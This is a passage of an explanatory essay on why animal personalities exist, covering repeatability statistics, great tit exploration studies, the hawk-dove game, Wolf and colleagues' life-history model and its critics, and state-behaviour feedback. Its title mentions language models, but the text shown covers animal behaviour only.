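# Why animal personalities exist: adaptive and state-dependent explanations, and what they imply for consistency in language models

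## What animal personality is and why it needs explaining

Biologists use the term "animal personality" for differences in behaviour between individuals of one population that persist over time or across situations. Two animals of the same species, age and sex can react quite differently to a predator or an unfamiliar place, and the bolder of the two is often still the bolder weeks later. Biologists have reported such differences in apes, rodents, birds, fish, insects and octopuses. They use the term to describe a statistical pattern in what animals do, without making any claim about an animal's inner life.

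Behavioural ecologists, who study how natural selection shapes behaviour, were slow to take an interest in the pattern. *Natural selection and avian personality in a fluctuating environment* (Dingemanse, 2003) recounts that they long regarded variation within a population as noise around an adaptive average. That view became harder to hold once researchers had tested the same animals twice.

### Fast and slow great tits

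The great tit is a small woodland songbird that nests readily in boxes, which makes it easy to catch, mark and catch again. Between 1998 and 2001, Dingemanse and colleagues took 1,070 wild birds from two Dutch woods. They usually kept each bird in a cage overnight and the next morning let it fly, without handling it, into a sealed room with five artificial wooden trees. An observer behind a one-way screen counted the bird's flights and hops during the first two minutes, and this count is the bird's exploration score. Birds with high scores are called "fast" explorers and birds with low scores "slow" explorers. Earlier laboratory studies had timed how long a bird took to reach the fourth or fifth tree, but 48% of the wild birds had still not reached the fifth after ten minutes, so timing would not have distinguished between them.

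In laboratory work with hand-reared birds, those that explored a room quickly also approached strange objects sooner and started more fights with unfamiliar birds. They formed foraging routines quickly but were slow to adjust them when the food supply changed.

The team recaptured 218 of the wild birds and tested them again, on average four to six months after the first test, to see how well the first score predicted the second.

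### Repeatability

The usual answer to that question is a number called repeatability, the share of all variation in a behaviour that lies between individuals and not within them:

repeatability = variance between individuals ÷ (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Variance here is the average squared distance from the mean. In an imaginary population, half the birds are slow, averaging 14 moves per test over many tests, and half are fast, averaging 20. Each bird's own average is 3 moves from the population mean of 17, so the variance between individuals is 3 × 3 = 9. Each day, a bird scores either 4 above or 4 below its own average, equally often. The variance within individuals is therefore 4 × 4 = 16, the total variance is 25, and repeatability is 9/25, or 0.36. A slow bird scores 10 or 18, and a fast one scores 16 or 24. If we test one of each on a random day,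 the slow bird scores higher one time in four.

Real animals are about that consistent. *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation* (Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, 2025) puts the average repeatability of behaviour at around 0.37, with most values between zero and 0.8. That average comes from 759 estimates across 98 species. Aggression and habitat choice are among the more repeatable behaviours, while mate preference and migration are among the less repeatable. *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* (2020) gives a similar figure of roughly 40%. Dingemanse's great tits fall within this range, with repeatabilities from 0.27 to 0.66 across the four combinations of sex and wood, though the highest value is based on eleven females and the four did not differ significantly.

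The average repeatability of 0.37 is a rough figure and mainly a vertebrate one, because vertebrates supply about two thirds of the estimates. Dochtermann, Sekhar and Nakagawa (2025), in *Ungeneralizable generalizations*, recalculated 43 averages from meta-analyses of animal behaviour as if vertebrates had supplied 5% of the data, roughly their share of animal species, instead of the actual 65%. The typical average was off by about 35%. Differences between individuals last, but they fade over time. *Novelty at second glance*, a meta-analysis of tests in which animals meet unfamiliar objects, found responses more repeatable in short-term than in long-term studies.

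Repeatability can differ between two studies even when the animals in each differ from one another by the same amount. If the imaginary birds varied by only 2 moves from day to day instead of 4, repeatability would rise to 9/13, or 0.69, although fast and slow birds would be as far apart as before. Statistical corrections can also raise repeatability. Great tits explore faster as the year runs from July to June, and Dingemanse removed that seasonal trend before calculating repeatability, which takes some variance out of the denominator. Dingemanse did this deliberately, but Nakagawa and colleagues point out that many published values contain such a correction only because standard software leaves out the relevant variance by default.

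Even specialists disagree about what repeatability means. Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä surveyed 430 researchers for *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research*. Some 43% took repeatability to measure how much individuals differ in their average behaviour, while 38% took it to measure, wholly or partly, how much individuals change their behaviour. Repeatability depends on both, so papers should report the two variances separately, but fewer than a third of the 88 papers in the same survey did.

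Beekman and Jordan (2017), in *Does the field of animal personality provide any new insights*, go further and doubt that the concept is useful. They object that nobody has set a minimum repeatability for personality, so any correlation counts as evidence for it and no data could count against it. This seems too strong, since a study could test for repeatability and find none. But they are right to criticize researchers who stop once they find a value above zero, because that value describes a difference between animals without explaining its cause.

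### Reaction norms and syndromes

An animal can change its behaviour and still be consistent. Suppose one bird makes 12 moves on its first exploration test and 2 more on each later test, while another makes 18 moves and then 4 more each time. Both birds explore more with each test, but the second is always faster. Biologists describe this with the reaction norm, which combines an individual's average behaviour with the way its behaviour changes with conditions. On a graph, it is a line whose height shows the average and whose slope shows the change. Dingemanse and Wolf (2010), in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, treat individuals as consistent if they keep their rank order, whatever the slope of their lines.

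Wild great tits differ in both how much they explore (height) and how much their exploration changes over repeat tests (slope). Dingemanse, Bouwman and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in personality and behavioural plasticity across four populations*, ran the novel-room test in four European populations and found repeatabilities between 0.34 and 0.42. Birds explored more on repeat tests, and those with high first scores increased the most, so the differences between individuals grew. In earlier work on hand-reared birds, the differences had disappeared as the birds got used to the test. It is not clear why the results differ. Dingemanse and colleagues called for experiments to check that habituation, rather than a hidden factor, had produced the pattern in the wild birds.

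A behavioural syndrome is a correlation between different behaviours across individuals. In many populations of the three-spined stickleback, a small fish, more active individuals also tend to be more aggressive, more exploratory and bolder. The correlation has to hold between the individuals' averages. If every fish became more active and more aggressive on warm days, the two behaviours would rise and fall together, but this would not be a syndrome because the fish would not differ from one another.

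### The puzzle

Animal personality needs explaining because behaviour, unlike bone, can change within seconds. An animal that adjusts its behaviour to each situation should leave more offspring than one that keeps the same tendency in all of them. *The Evolution of Animal Personalities* (Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues, 2013) gives examples of how inflexibility can harm an animal. High aggression may help a female spider against intruders on her territory, but a female that is just as aggressive during courtship may kill and eat all her suitors and have no mate when it is time to lay eggs. A salamander larva benefits from moving about when no predator is near, but does badly if it keeps moving when one is.

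Even if flexibility were impossible, the differences between individuals would still need explaining, because selection should remove them. If fast exploration leads to more surviving offspring than slow exploration, fast birds should become more common each generation until slow ones are gone. If an intermediate speed is best, the population should converge on it. This argument requires the differences to be at least partly heritable, and in great tits they are. By comparing parents with offspring, and siblings with each other, Dingemanse estimated that genetic differences account for between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in exploration score among wild birds. The variation persists even though selection can act on it.

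An explanation of animal personality therefore has to cover why individuals differ at all, why the differences last, and why different behaviours go together, so that fast explorers are also more aggressive. Explaining one of these can leave the others unexplained. For example, hunger may explain why one bird takes more risks than its neighbour this morning, but a meal would end the difference, so hunger alone cannot explain why the same bird is still bolder next spring.

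### Mechanism and evolution

The question of why animal personalities exist also has two kinds of answer. An explanation by mechanism describes what inside the animal produces the behaviour. In rodents, for example, bold and aggressive individuals respond to stress with a more reactive sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, while shy ones respond more strongly through a hormonal system that runs from the brain to the adrenal glands. An evolutionary explanation describes why natural selection has kept this machinery and why both versions persist in one population. The two kinds of explanation are compatible, and a complete account needs both. Tracing boldness to a hormone does not explain why some animals have more of that hormone than others, generation after generation.

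Mechanism enters the evolutionary argument directly only in what is often called the constraints view. It holds that personalities exist because many behaviours share the same genes or hormones, so an animal cannot change one without changing the rest. As evidence, Wolf and colleagues cite testosterone, which in several bird species links greater mating effort in males to less care for their young. They also cite genes with several effects, which researchers suspect link fighting, responses to predators and wasteful killing in an American desert spider. On this view, the spider's habit of eating its suitors is a harmful side effect of aggression that helps it in other situations.

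The objection is that these links can evolve. If a shared hormone makes animals aggressive at the wrong moment, mutations that weaken the link should spread, and over enough generations selection should separate the linked behaviours. Wolf and colleagues suggest two reasons this might not happen. A more flexible system might require several mutations, with each intermediate step worse than the present arrangement, so selection would never produce it. Or flexibility might do more harm than good, because an animal has to use time and effort to assess its situation. In the second case, selection favours rigidity, so it is no longer a constraint in the ordinary sense.

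Both replies are plausible, but neither justifies assuming a constraint before looking for one. The constraints view also has a gap that neither reply addresses. A shared hormone can explain why boldness and aggression occur together, but not why a population continues to include both bold, aggressive animals and shy, mild ones when one type presumably does better.

### State

Another group of explanations starts from differences in state, since animals are rarely in the same state even when they look alike. State means any feature of an individual or its surroundings that changes what it stands to gain or lose from its actions, such as size, energy reserves, experience or rank. An animal in poor condition may benefit from taking a risk that a well-fed one should avoid, so the two behave differently even though each is doing the best it can. A single state often affects several behaviours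 at once, which would explain syndromes without assuming that the behaviours share genes. For example, a large body may make it safer both to fight and to feed in the open.

Explaining differences in behaviour by differences in state is attractive, but so far it leaves open what produces the differences in state and what keeps them from disappearing. Dingemanse and Wolf note that several published models simply assume that individuals differ in state.

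Luck produces some of the differences between individuals. One animal grows up with plenty of food and another does not, or one picks up a parasite. Varied surroundings can produce other differences. Among bluegill sunfish in North American lakes, some individuals feed mostly near the shore and others mostly in open water, with different foraging tactics and slightly different fins. The fish do not sort themselves perfectly, so both types live in both habitats. Year-to-year changes in conditions are a less reliable explanation than many biologists suppose. Where generations do not overlap, all the genetic types face the same series of good and bad years, and the type that does best over the whole series should eventually replace the others. Great tits live long enough for generations to overlap, so fluctuating selection remains a possible explanation for them.

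Whether a difference in state lasts depends on the kind of state. Some states, such as sex or adult body size, are stable because they are hard or impossible to change. Others, such as energy reserves and experience, are labile, meaning that they change easily, including through the animal's own behaviour. Many models of personality rely on labile states, so they also need a process that preserves the difference, such as a loop in which the behaviour feeds back on the state that caused it.

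"State" may also be so broad a term that some state or other could explain anything. Dingemanse and Wolf propose changing the state in an experiment and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. A negative result would not by itself rule the state out, because the state might have shaped behaviour only early in life, or state and behaviour might be linked genetically. The most obvious states do not always explain the behaviour. In the wild great tits, exploration score was unrelated to age, to body condition at fledging or to condition at the time of the test. Many other studies have found lasting differences between animals after controlling for the states that seemed relevant. Either the researchers measured the wrong states, or something besides state can keep different types in a population.

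### The hawk-dove game

One such process is negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does better the rarer it is, so several types can coexist. The standard illustration comes from game theory, which the biologist John Maynard Smith brought to the study of animal conflict.

Animals meet in pairs to contest something worth V offspring, say a patch of food. A "hawk" always fights. A "dove" threatens but gives way if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, one gains V and the other is hurt and loses D, so a hawk can expect (V − D)/2 on average. Two doves share V. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole of V and the dove gets nothing. With V = 2 and D = 10, the average payoffs are these:

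| | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −4 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A population made up entirely of hawks or entirely of doves is unstable. Among doves earning 1 each, a single hawk earns 2, so its offspring spread. Among hawks losing 4 each, a single dove earns 0, so its offspring spread too. The two types do equally well at some mix in between. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk earns p(V − D)/2 + (1 − p)V on average and a dove earns (1 − p)V/2. Setting the two equal gives p = V/D, here 2/10, or 20%, where both types earn 0.8. Hawks do better than doves when their share is below 20% and worse when it is above, so it moves back toward 20%. The formula holds as long as the harm from injury, D, is larger than the value of the prize, V. If D is smaller, hawks take over completely.

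The mixture is stable but not good for the animals. A population of doves would earn 1 each instead of 0.8, but hawks could invade it. Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once the strategy is common. In this game, the evolutionarily stable strategy is to play hawk 20% of the time. Against a population that does so, a pure hawk and a pure dove each earn 0.8, the same as everyone else, so neither spreads. If either pure type becomes slightly more common by chance, it declines again, because the mixed strategy earns more against that type than the type earns against itself.

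So one best type need not replace the others when a type's value depends on how many animals share it. But the game doesn't determine which animals play hawk. A population can play hawk 20% of the time if one animal in five always fights, or if every animal fights in one encounter out of five, picked at random. The average payoffs are the same, but only the first population has personalities. Wolf and colleagues cite fruit fly larvae as a natural case of fixed types. The larvae come in "rover" and "sitter" forms with different foraging habits. These forms depend on variants of a single gene, and each variant does best when rare. In other species, a rarity advantage could instead maintain a population of genetically identical animals that all switch between behaviors.

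Individuals will stick to a role only if something is added to the game, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that being watched by other animals could be enough. Suppose animals observe each other's contests, then give way to any opponent that fought last time and attack any that did not. This rule benefits the animals that follow it only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour. But once enough animals follow it, an individual known to have fought gains by fighting again, because its next opponent will back down. Real contests show a similar pattern. In a survey of several animal groups, previous winners were almost twice as likely to win their next contest as they would otherwise have been, and previous losers were less than a fifth as likely, even when the opponent was new and the two animals did not otherwise differ. Biologists do not yet understand these effects well, and such a convention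 is only one possible explanation.

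## Animals with more to lose take fewer risks: the life-history model of 2007

The hawk-dove game shows how an advantage to rare types can keep two behaviours in a population, but not why any one animal should stick to its role. In 2007, Max Wolf, Sander van Doorn, Olof Leimar and Franz Weissing proposed an answer based on how much each animal can still expect to reproduce. In their model, some animals breed early and others postpone breeding, and both types persist because the rarer one has an advantage. An animal's type then determines how much danger it should accept from rivals and predators. *Adaptive Individual Differences*, Wolf's 2009 doctoral thesis, reprints the paper with its proofs and two published disputes over it.

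The key state in this model is residual reproductive value, the reproduction an animal can still expect. An animal that dies loses all of it, so one that expects many more offspring should avoid a danger that one expecting few should accept for the same reward. Colin Clark called this the asset-protection principle in a 1994 paper on how animals respond to predators. Dingemanse and Wolf stress that risk here means danger to life, not an uncertain reward.

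The principle explains differences in caution only if animals already differ in what they have to lose, so the model must first explain that difference.

### A life of two years

The animals in the model live for two years and can breed at the end of each. Their habitat has resources of high and low quality, which we can think of as good and poor territories. Every animal uses a poor territory in its first year, but can spend part of that year exploring to find a good one for the second. Its exploration intensity, x, is heritable and runs from 0 (superficial) to 1 (thorough). For simplicity, x is also the animal's chance of having a good territory in its second year. Otherwise it uses a poor one again.

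Exploring reduces early reproduction. The probability of breeding in the first year is (1 − x)^β, where a higher β means exploring reduces it more. If β is 1, an animal with x = 0.5 has a 50% chance. The chance is 42% if β is 1.25, the value used in the published figures, and 0.1% if β is 10. A high β describes a species that can hardly raise young and look for a new territory in the same season.

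Crowding lowers the value of a territory. An animal that breeds on a territory of a given quality produces this many offspring:

F = f ÷ (1 + αN)

Here f is the number of offspring an animal would have without competitors, N is the number of animals using territories of that quality, and α is the strength of competition. Good territories have a higher f than poor ones. Animals reproduce asexually in the basic version of the model, so an animal that leaves one offspring in its lifetime replaces itself.

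### Why thorough and superficial explorers coexist

In the published simulations, f is 3.5 for good territories and 3.0 for poor ones, and α is 0.005. With these values, the population settles into two extreme types. Each year, 500 thorough explorers (x = 1) and 250 superficial ones (x = 0) are in their first year of life, and there are equal numbers of each type in their second year.

The 750 one-year-olds and the 250 superficial two-year-olds share the poor territories. That makes 1,000 animals, and each one that breeds has 3.0/(1 + 5) = 0.5 offspring. Only the 500 thorough two-year-olds use the good territories, where each has 3.5/(1 + 2.5) = 1. The table compares the two types with an animal that explores at half intensity, using β = 1.25:

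| | First year | Second year | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough (x = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Superficial (x = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Intermediate (x = 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Both extreme types replace themselves exactly, and each does better when it is rare, so neither can drive out the other. If all the animals were thorough explorers, a single superficial one would find the poor territories less crowded and leave 1.7 offspring over its two years. If all were superficial, the good territories would be empty, and a single thorough explorer would leave 3.5 offspring.

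This holds as long as f for good territories is above 1 and below twice the f for poor ones, which is 6 here. Below 1, thorough explorers could not replace themselves even without competitors. Above the upper limit, so many thorough explorers would crowd the poor territories in their first year that a superficial explorer could not raise one offspring in two attempts.

Intermediate explorers do worse than both extremes if β is greater than 1. At the equilibrium, an animal with intensity x has on average 0.5 × (1 − x)^β offspring in its first year and 0.5 × (1 − x) + x in its second. The total is 1 at both extremes but below 1 for every intermediate x, because a β above 1 makes (1 − x)^β smaller than 1 − x. An intermediate explorer therefore gives up more breeding in the first year than it can expect to regain in the second. If β were below 1, intermediate explorers would do better than both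 extremes and would spread.

### The same danger with different stakes

After the first breeding season, a thorough explorer will produce an average of one more offspring, and a superficial explorer an average of half of one. Suppose each animal can now feed near a predator. A bold animal has a 10% chance of dying, but if it survives, it produces an average of 0.1 more offspring in the second year. A shy animal gains nothing and always survives.

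A thorough explorer expects 1 offspring if it is shy and 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 if it is bold, so it should avoid the risk. A superficial explorer expects 0.5 if it is shy and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 if it is bold, so it should take the risk. The reward and the danger are the same for both, but the superficial explorer loses only half as much by dying.

More generally, let R be the reproduction an animal still expects, b the gain from boldness and γ the probability of dying. Boldness pays if (1 − γ)(R + b) is greater than R, which means that b has to be greater than R × γ/(1 − γ). The fraction γ/(1 − γ) is the odds of dying, and Wolf writes it as Γ. The two types behave differently when

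½Γ < b < Γ

With a 10% risk of death, Γ is 0.111, so the gain has to lie between 0.056 and 0.111 for the two types to differ. Both should be shy below that range and bold above it. The upper limit is twice the lower one because thorough explorers have twice as much to lose. If the two types' prospects were more alike, the range would be narrower. Asset protection therefore predicts that animals will differ only in dangerous situations where the reward roughly balances the danger.

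The calculation also depends on both types facing the same danger. If thorough explorers were better at escaping and had only a 5% chance of dying, a bold one would expect 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, so it should be bold despite having more to lose. Other models of personality start from that possibility.

### From one risk to a personality

Wolf's team modeled fights between animals with a version of the hawk-dove game. Opponents contest a prize worth 0.1 offspring, and when two hawks meet, the loser dies with probability 0.5. In Maynard Smith's game, an injury lowers every animal's payoff by the same amount, D. In Wolf's version, the reduction is the chance of dying multiplied by what the animal has to lose, about 0.5 for a thorough explorer and 0.25 for a superficial one.

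By the earlier formula, V/D, a thorough explorer benefits from playing hawk only if fewer than about 20% of its opponents are hawks. For a superficial explorer, the limit is about 40%. Superficial explorers make up a third of the population, so if they all play hawk and the thorough explorers all play dove, a third of the animals are hawks. That is above the thorough explorers' limit and below the superficial explorers', so neither group gains by switching. The model therefore predicts which animals fight, which the original game could not do. More generally, the thesis proves that superficial explorers play hawk more often whenever the prize is smaller than the loser's probability of dying. With a larger prize, every animal should fight.

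The difference counts as a personality only if it extends over several occasions, so the team simulated populations in which each animal faced two risky situations between its breeding seasons. Every animal had a separate heritable tendency for each situation, so natural selection could have produced animals that were aggressive in one and mild in the other. In 20 simulations with two successive contests, superficial explorers evolved to be aggressive in both and thorough explorers in neither. In another 20, in which the two situations were a predator and a contest, superficial explorers became bold and aggressive, while thorough explorers became shy and mild.

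In this behavioural syndrome, no gene or hormone acts on both boldness and aggression. The two behaviours go together because both depend on how much the animal can still expect to reproduce. The basic simulations leave some doubt about this explanation, because the simulated animals reproduce asexually and so pass on exploration, boldness and aggression together.

A version of the model with sexual reproduction removes that doubt. Five genes of small effect control exploration, and others control two reaction norms, which set how an animal's boldness and aggression depend on its exploration intensity. Each reaction norm could evolve to rise or fall with exploration intensity. Mating reshuffles all the genes in every generation, so a lucky combination does not stay together for long. The population now contains the whole range from superficial to thorough explorers, instead of splitting into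 two types. The more superficially an animal explores, the bolder and more aggressive it is. Across ten simulations, the correlation between boldness and aggression ranged from 0.40 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.65.

The continuous range looks more like real populations, where most animals are neither extremely bold nor extremely shy. The result may also help explain why animals are not more flexible. The simulated animals adjust their behaviour to their state, and they behave consistently because that state stays the same across situations.

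The team also made predictions beyond exploration. Residual reproductive value should differ between high- and low-ranking animals, between animals that leave their birthplace and those that stay, and between territory owners and "floaters" without a territory. In each case, the animals with worse reproductive prospects should take more risks in every activity that could kill them, including defending a brood or courting in the open. The team did not claim to explain traits such as cooperativeness, which need not involve danger.

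### How one type becomes two

Two types may be able to coexist even if evolution would never produce them from a single type. Massol and Crochet (2008), in *Do animal personalities emerge?*, accepted the proof of coexistence but asked what would happen in a population whose members all started with the same exploration intensity. They worked out which rare mutants would spread for each possible starting intensity.

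With β at 1.25, such a population evolves in small steps toward an intermediate intensity of exploration, called a branching point. There, mutants that explore slightly more or slightly less do better than the majority, and the population splits. With β at 1.8 there is no branching point, and the population ends up with a single intensity that mutants with slightly different intensities cannot invade. With β at 1.6, whether the population splits depends on where it starts, and with β at 10 it ends in one of two uniform states. Massol and Crochet concluded that personalities might not emerge in species that find it hard to combine exploring with raising young.

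Wolf's team responded by running 1,100 more simulations. They drew 100 random values of β between 1 and 10 and, for each value, started populations at 11 different intensities from 0 to 1. Every population ended up with the two extreme types.

The results differ because the two sides made different assumptions about mutation. Massol and Crochet used a standard method in which mutants appear one at a time and differ only slightly from their parents. In the simulations, several mutants could be present at once, and mutation sizes had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is large for a trait that only ranges from 0 to 1.

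The model's equations show how much a mutation must reduce exploration in order to spread. In a population of thorough explorers with the published values of f, a mutant with intensity x can spread if (1 − x)^(β − 1) is greater than 1/6. With β at 1.25, almost any reduction is enough. With β at 2, the mutant needs an x below 0.83. With β at 10, it needs an x below 0.18, so a single mutation has to turn a thorough explorer into a nearly superficial one.

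The team argued that such mutations are realistic because a species may already have a genetic switch between two well-functioning ways of life, and a mutation that disables the switch would leave its carrier permanently in one of them. Some species may well have such a switch, but the model does not explain how it evolved. The proof of coexistence therefore still holds for any β above 1, but how a population reaches coexistence depends on genetics when β is high. The sexual version does not remove this dependence, because its published results also use β = 1.25. It does show that personalities need not come as two distinct types, which is useful because Massol and Crochet had also pointed out that sexual reproduction can prevent a clean split.

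The team also replied that their main claim does not depend on this trade-off, because any lasting difference in residual reproductive value should produce differences in caution. That is right, but it makes the model less appealing, because if rank or territory replaces exploration as the source of the difference, something else has to explain why animals differ in rank or territory.

A later model, in Chan and Kim's (2014) *An Age-Structured Approach to Modelling Behavioural Variation Maintained by Life-History Trade-Offs*, offers some independent support for the coexistence of shy and bold animals. In this model, boldness itself is the heritable trait. Shy animals breed late in life and bold ones early, and animals compete mainly with others of similar boldness. A population that started with intermediate boldness developed peaks at the shy and bold extremes, even when the timing of reproduction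 was the only trade-off. However, the model doesn't explain why the behaviours go together, because it assumes that bold animals are aggressive and explore superficially.

### Whether the differences last

McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution of animal personalities*, raised the more serious objection that asset protection tends to make animals more alike. Animals with little to lose take risks, and the survivors collect rewards that give them more to lose. Those that already have much to lose play safe and collect little, so the two groups should converge over a long life.

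With the numbers used above, this could happen quickly. Suppose an animal must choose repeatedly between boldness and shyness before the second breeding season, and each bold choice brings a gain of 0.1 and a 10% risk of death. Boldness is the better choice as long as the animal has less than 0.9 to lose. A superficial explorer starts with 0.5, so it should take the risk four times, after which it has 0.9. About a third of these animals die. The survivors have no more reason to be bold than thorough explorers do, so the two types now behave alike.

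The 2007 simulations do not show this convergence because the animals face only a few risks, each with a small reward. The animals also cannot respond to earlier results. They can evolve a different tendency for each contest, but winning the first cannot make an animal more careful in the second. McElreath and colleagues concluded that the model works for animals with very short lives, or where an early decision has such large consequences that later risks hardly matter. They doubted that either condition applies to long-lived animals such as humans.

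They also found the same effect on a smaller scale. If an animal can expect a valuable contest later in the season, that contest adds to what it has to lose when it meets a predator. A superficial explorer that expects 0.5 future offspring should be bold to gain another 0.06, because 0.9 × 0.56 is 0.504. If it also expects to gain 0.1 from a later contest, it should be shy, because boldness gives it 0.9 × 0.66, or 0.594, and shyness gives it 0.6. When McElreath and colleagues reproduced the model, they found a range of payoffs in which every animal is shy with predators but superficial explorers still fight more, so boldness and aggression no longer go together. The original paper had plotted this range but did not discuss the reason for it.

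Wolf's team agreed that risky behaviour can erode differences if it builds up large assets, but replied that a reward is an asset only if it increases future reproduction. An animal that turns the reward into offspring at once has no more to lose afterwards than before. They also argued that long-lived animals make some decisions repeatedly, such as how thoroughly to explore, so they can rebuild their assets as well as use them up. Animals make other decisions only once, such as where to settle, but the effects are too large for everyday risks to cancel out.

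The point about immediate rewards is correct, but it does not apply to their published model. In that model, an animal benefits from its winnings only if it survives to breed at the end of the second year, so the winnings are assets. The point about repeated decisions is less convincing, because an animal could choose differently each time, and the reply does not explain why the same animals should keep choosing thorough exploration.

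The team conceded that some animals change. Hover wasps, for example, take risks while they are far from becoming the breeder in their group and avoid risks once they are close. Asset protection explains this switch from bold to cautious well, but in such cases it explains a change in behavior rather than a lifelong personality.

So McElreath and colleagues were right that the 2007 model does not by itself explain consistency over a long life, although their objection does not apply to every species. Dingemanse and Wolf later described cases in which asset protection leaves the differences between individuals intact. Everyday rewards may be small compared with the initial difference in prospects. The rewards may also go to relatives, as when an animal risks its life to feed a sibling's young, which leaves it with no more to lose than before. *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments*,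 a 2024 review, adds that if genetically shy animals also have slow metabolisms, they may keep their energy reserves for longer when food is short and so continue to have more to protect.

By 2013, Wolf and colleagues themselves counted expected future reproduction among the labile states, so it too needs a process that preserves the differences.

### When the rewards and dangers come

In a follow-up study in Wolf's thesis, van Doorn and colleagues look for such a process in the timing of rewards and dangers. They begin with a simulated population of about 24,000 animals that make two irreversible decisions early in life.

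One decision is where to feed. A habitat with many predators is dangerous for small animals but fairly safe for large ones, with a death rate of 0.08 per time step at birth and about 0.026 at maturity. In a sheltered habitat, parasites keep the death rate at 0.04 throughout life. The other decision is whether to breed at once on a poor territory or wait for a good one, where the same intake of food yields twice as much reproduction. There are only 3,000 good territories, and animals do not breed while waiting for one.

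Competition keeps both options for each decision in the population. For about 900 generations, animals in the simulation had to make the two decisions independently. When the researchers then allowed a link between the decisions to evolve, it became almost perfect within about 4,000 generations. Animals that queued also fed among predators, while those that bred at once sheltered.

An animal that survives the predators while it is small can expect to live long, so waiting for a good territory is worthwhile. An animal in the sheltered habitat is safer when young but has a shorter life ahead once it matures, so it does better to breed immediately. Among queuing animals, those that fed among predators left about 5% more offspring than those that sheltered. The animals didn't need to start life with different prospects, because their choice of habitat created the difference that mattered when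 they chose whether to wait or breed.

The example supports the idea of matching decisions better than the usual picture of bold and cautious animals. The study defines a decision as risky if it makes lifetime reproduction more variable, so queuing is risky. If risk instead means danger to life, the animals that feed among predators take a risk early on in exchange for safety later. The simulation also doesn't explain why animals stick to their decisions, since the researchers assumed that changing course would put them at too great a disadvantage.

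The study's general analysis returns to ordinary danger and covers decisions that increase both reproduction and the death rate. Taking such a risk has two opposing effects on how careful an animal is afterwards. Asset protection makes it more careful if the rewards are still to come. The "nothing-to-lose principle", as the study calls it, makes it less careful if the rewards come quickly and part of the danger comes later.

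Suppose an animal expects one offspring next year and can gain 0.07 offspring today by accepting a 10% risk of dying before then. It should refuse, because the risk would reduce its expected future offspring by 0.1. If an earlier risk has halved its chance of reaching next year, the reduction is only 0.05, and it should accept. Accepting lowers its expected future offspring further, so it has even less to lose from the next risk.

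The result limits the objection of McElreath and colleagues to cases where risk-taking mainly builds future reproduction. In those cases, bold animals should become cautious and the differences between animals should shrink. Where risk-taking brings quick rewards and delayed danger, small differences should grow, leading to a way of life that is, in the study's words, "live-fast-die-young" at one extreme and a cautious, late-breeding one at the other. The mathematics applies to decisions that each have a small effect and for which both options persist in the population, so it does not show how common either outcome is in nature. To find out, researchers need to know when the rewards and dangers of risk-taking arrive for a species, and whether animals become bolder when their prospects get worse.

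## Behaviour and bodily condition that reinforce each other

A difference in a labile state can last if it causes behaviour that preserves the difference. A bird in good condition may feed in the open and so stay in good condition, while a weaker bird hides and stays weak. But behaviour can also end the difference, as when a hungry bird takes risks to feed and is soon no hungrier than its neighbours. Biologists call it positive feedback when behaviour maintains or widens such differences, and negative feedback when it shrinks them. In these terms, McElreath's objection to the 2007 model was that asset protection tends to produce negative feedback.

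With positive feedback, an animal can have a consistent personality without a stable underlying trait. Sih, Mathot and colleagues (2014), in *Animal personality and state–behaviour feedbacks*, point out that a state and a behaviour that could each change quickly can keep each other stable. A small advantage in the first weeks of life may then determine how an animal behaves as an adult. Under negative feedback, even a large early difference should have little lasting effect.

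### When a gap grows and when it shrinks

Montalcini, Driver and Mendl (2025), in *Relevance of state–behaviour feedbacks for animal welfare*, describe the loop with two equations, which they take from Sih and colleagues:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + c × Bₜ₋₁

Bₜ = k × Sₜ

Here S is an animal's state and B its behaviour, and we can measure both as differences from the population average. The number c is the effect of behaviour on later state, and k is the effect of state on behaviour. The full version adds a random term to each equation. Without those terms, substituting the second equation into the first gives

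Sₜ = (1 + ck) × Sₜ₋₁

Each step therefore multiplies both every animal's distance from the average and the gap between any two animals by 1 + ck.

Suppose the state is fat and the behaviour is time spent feeding in the open. One animal starts 1 gram above the average and another 1 gram below, so the gap is 2 grams. If ck is 0.1, each step multiplies the gap by 1.1, and after seven steps it has about doubled, to 3.9 grams. If ck is −0.1, each step multiplies the gap by 0.9, and over the same seven steps it about halves, to just under 1 gram.

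Whether the gap grows depends only on the sign of the product ck. If fat makes an animal bolder and boldness makes it fatter, both effects are positive, so the product is positive and the gap grows. The gap also grows if both effects are negative, for example if fat animals hide less and hiding makes an animal thinner. It shrinks if the signs differ, for example if fat animals are less bold but boldness makes them fatter.

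In the equations, positive feedback makes a gap between animals grow forever. Sih and colleagues expect real loops to stop at biological limits, since an animal can only get so fat or so bold. But if every animal above the average drifts to the upper limit and every animal below it drifts to the lower limit, the population should end up with two distinct types, whereas most real populations show a continuous range. Sih and colleagues list this among the open questions. When negative feedback is so strong that ck is below −1, animals overcorrect, and the fatter of two animals becomes the thinner one at the next step.

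The equations also assume that state carries over in full from one step to the next. If a tenth of any difference in fat disappeared at each step, say because heavier animals burn more energy, a loop with ck = 0.1 would only just keep the gap constant. A weaker positive loop would slow the convergence without preventing it. So reinforcement between state and behaviour can explain a lasting difference only if it is strong enough to offset this loss.

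Whether a loop amplifies or dampens a change can depend on the surroundings. Montalcini and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a bored farm animal that starts looking for something to do. In a varied environment it finds something and the boredom fades, but in a bare pen the search brings only more monotony, which deepens the boredom. They also list loops that may already operate on farms. For example, a hen with a fractured keel bone (breastbone) lands less safely, and hazardous landings can cause more fractures. For many such loops, separate studies support each half, and it remains unclear how strongly the whole loop acts in any one animal.

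### The hungrier of two foragers

Rands and colleagues published an early, simple model of such a loop in 2003. Two animals share a refuge, and at each step each animal either rests there in safety or goes out to feed where predators hunt. Feeding together is better than feeding alone, because it reduces the danger or brings in more food. The animals differ only by chance, for instance because one has found a little less to eat.

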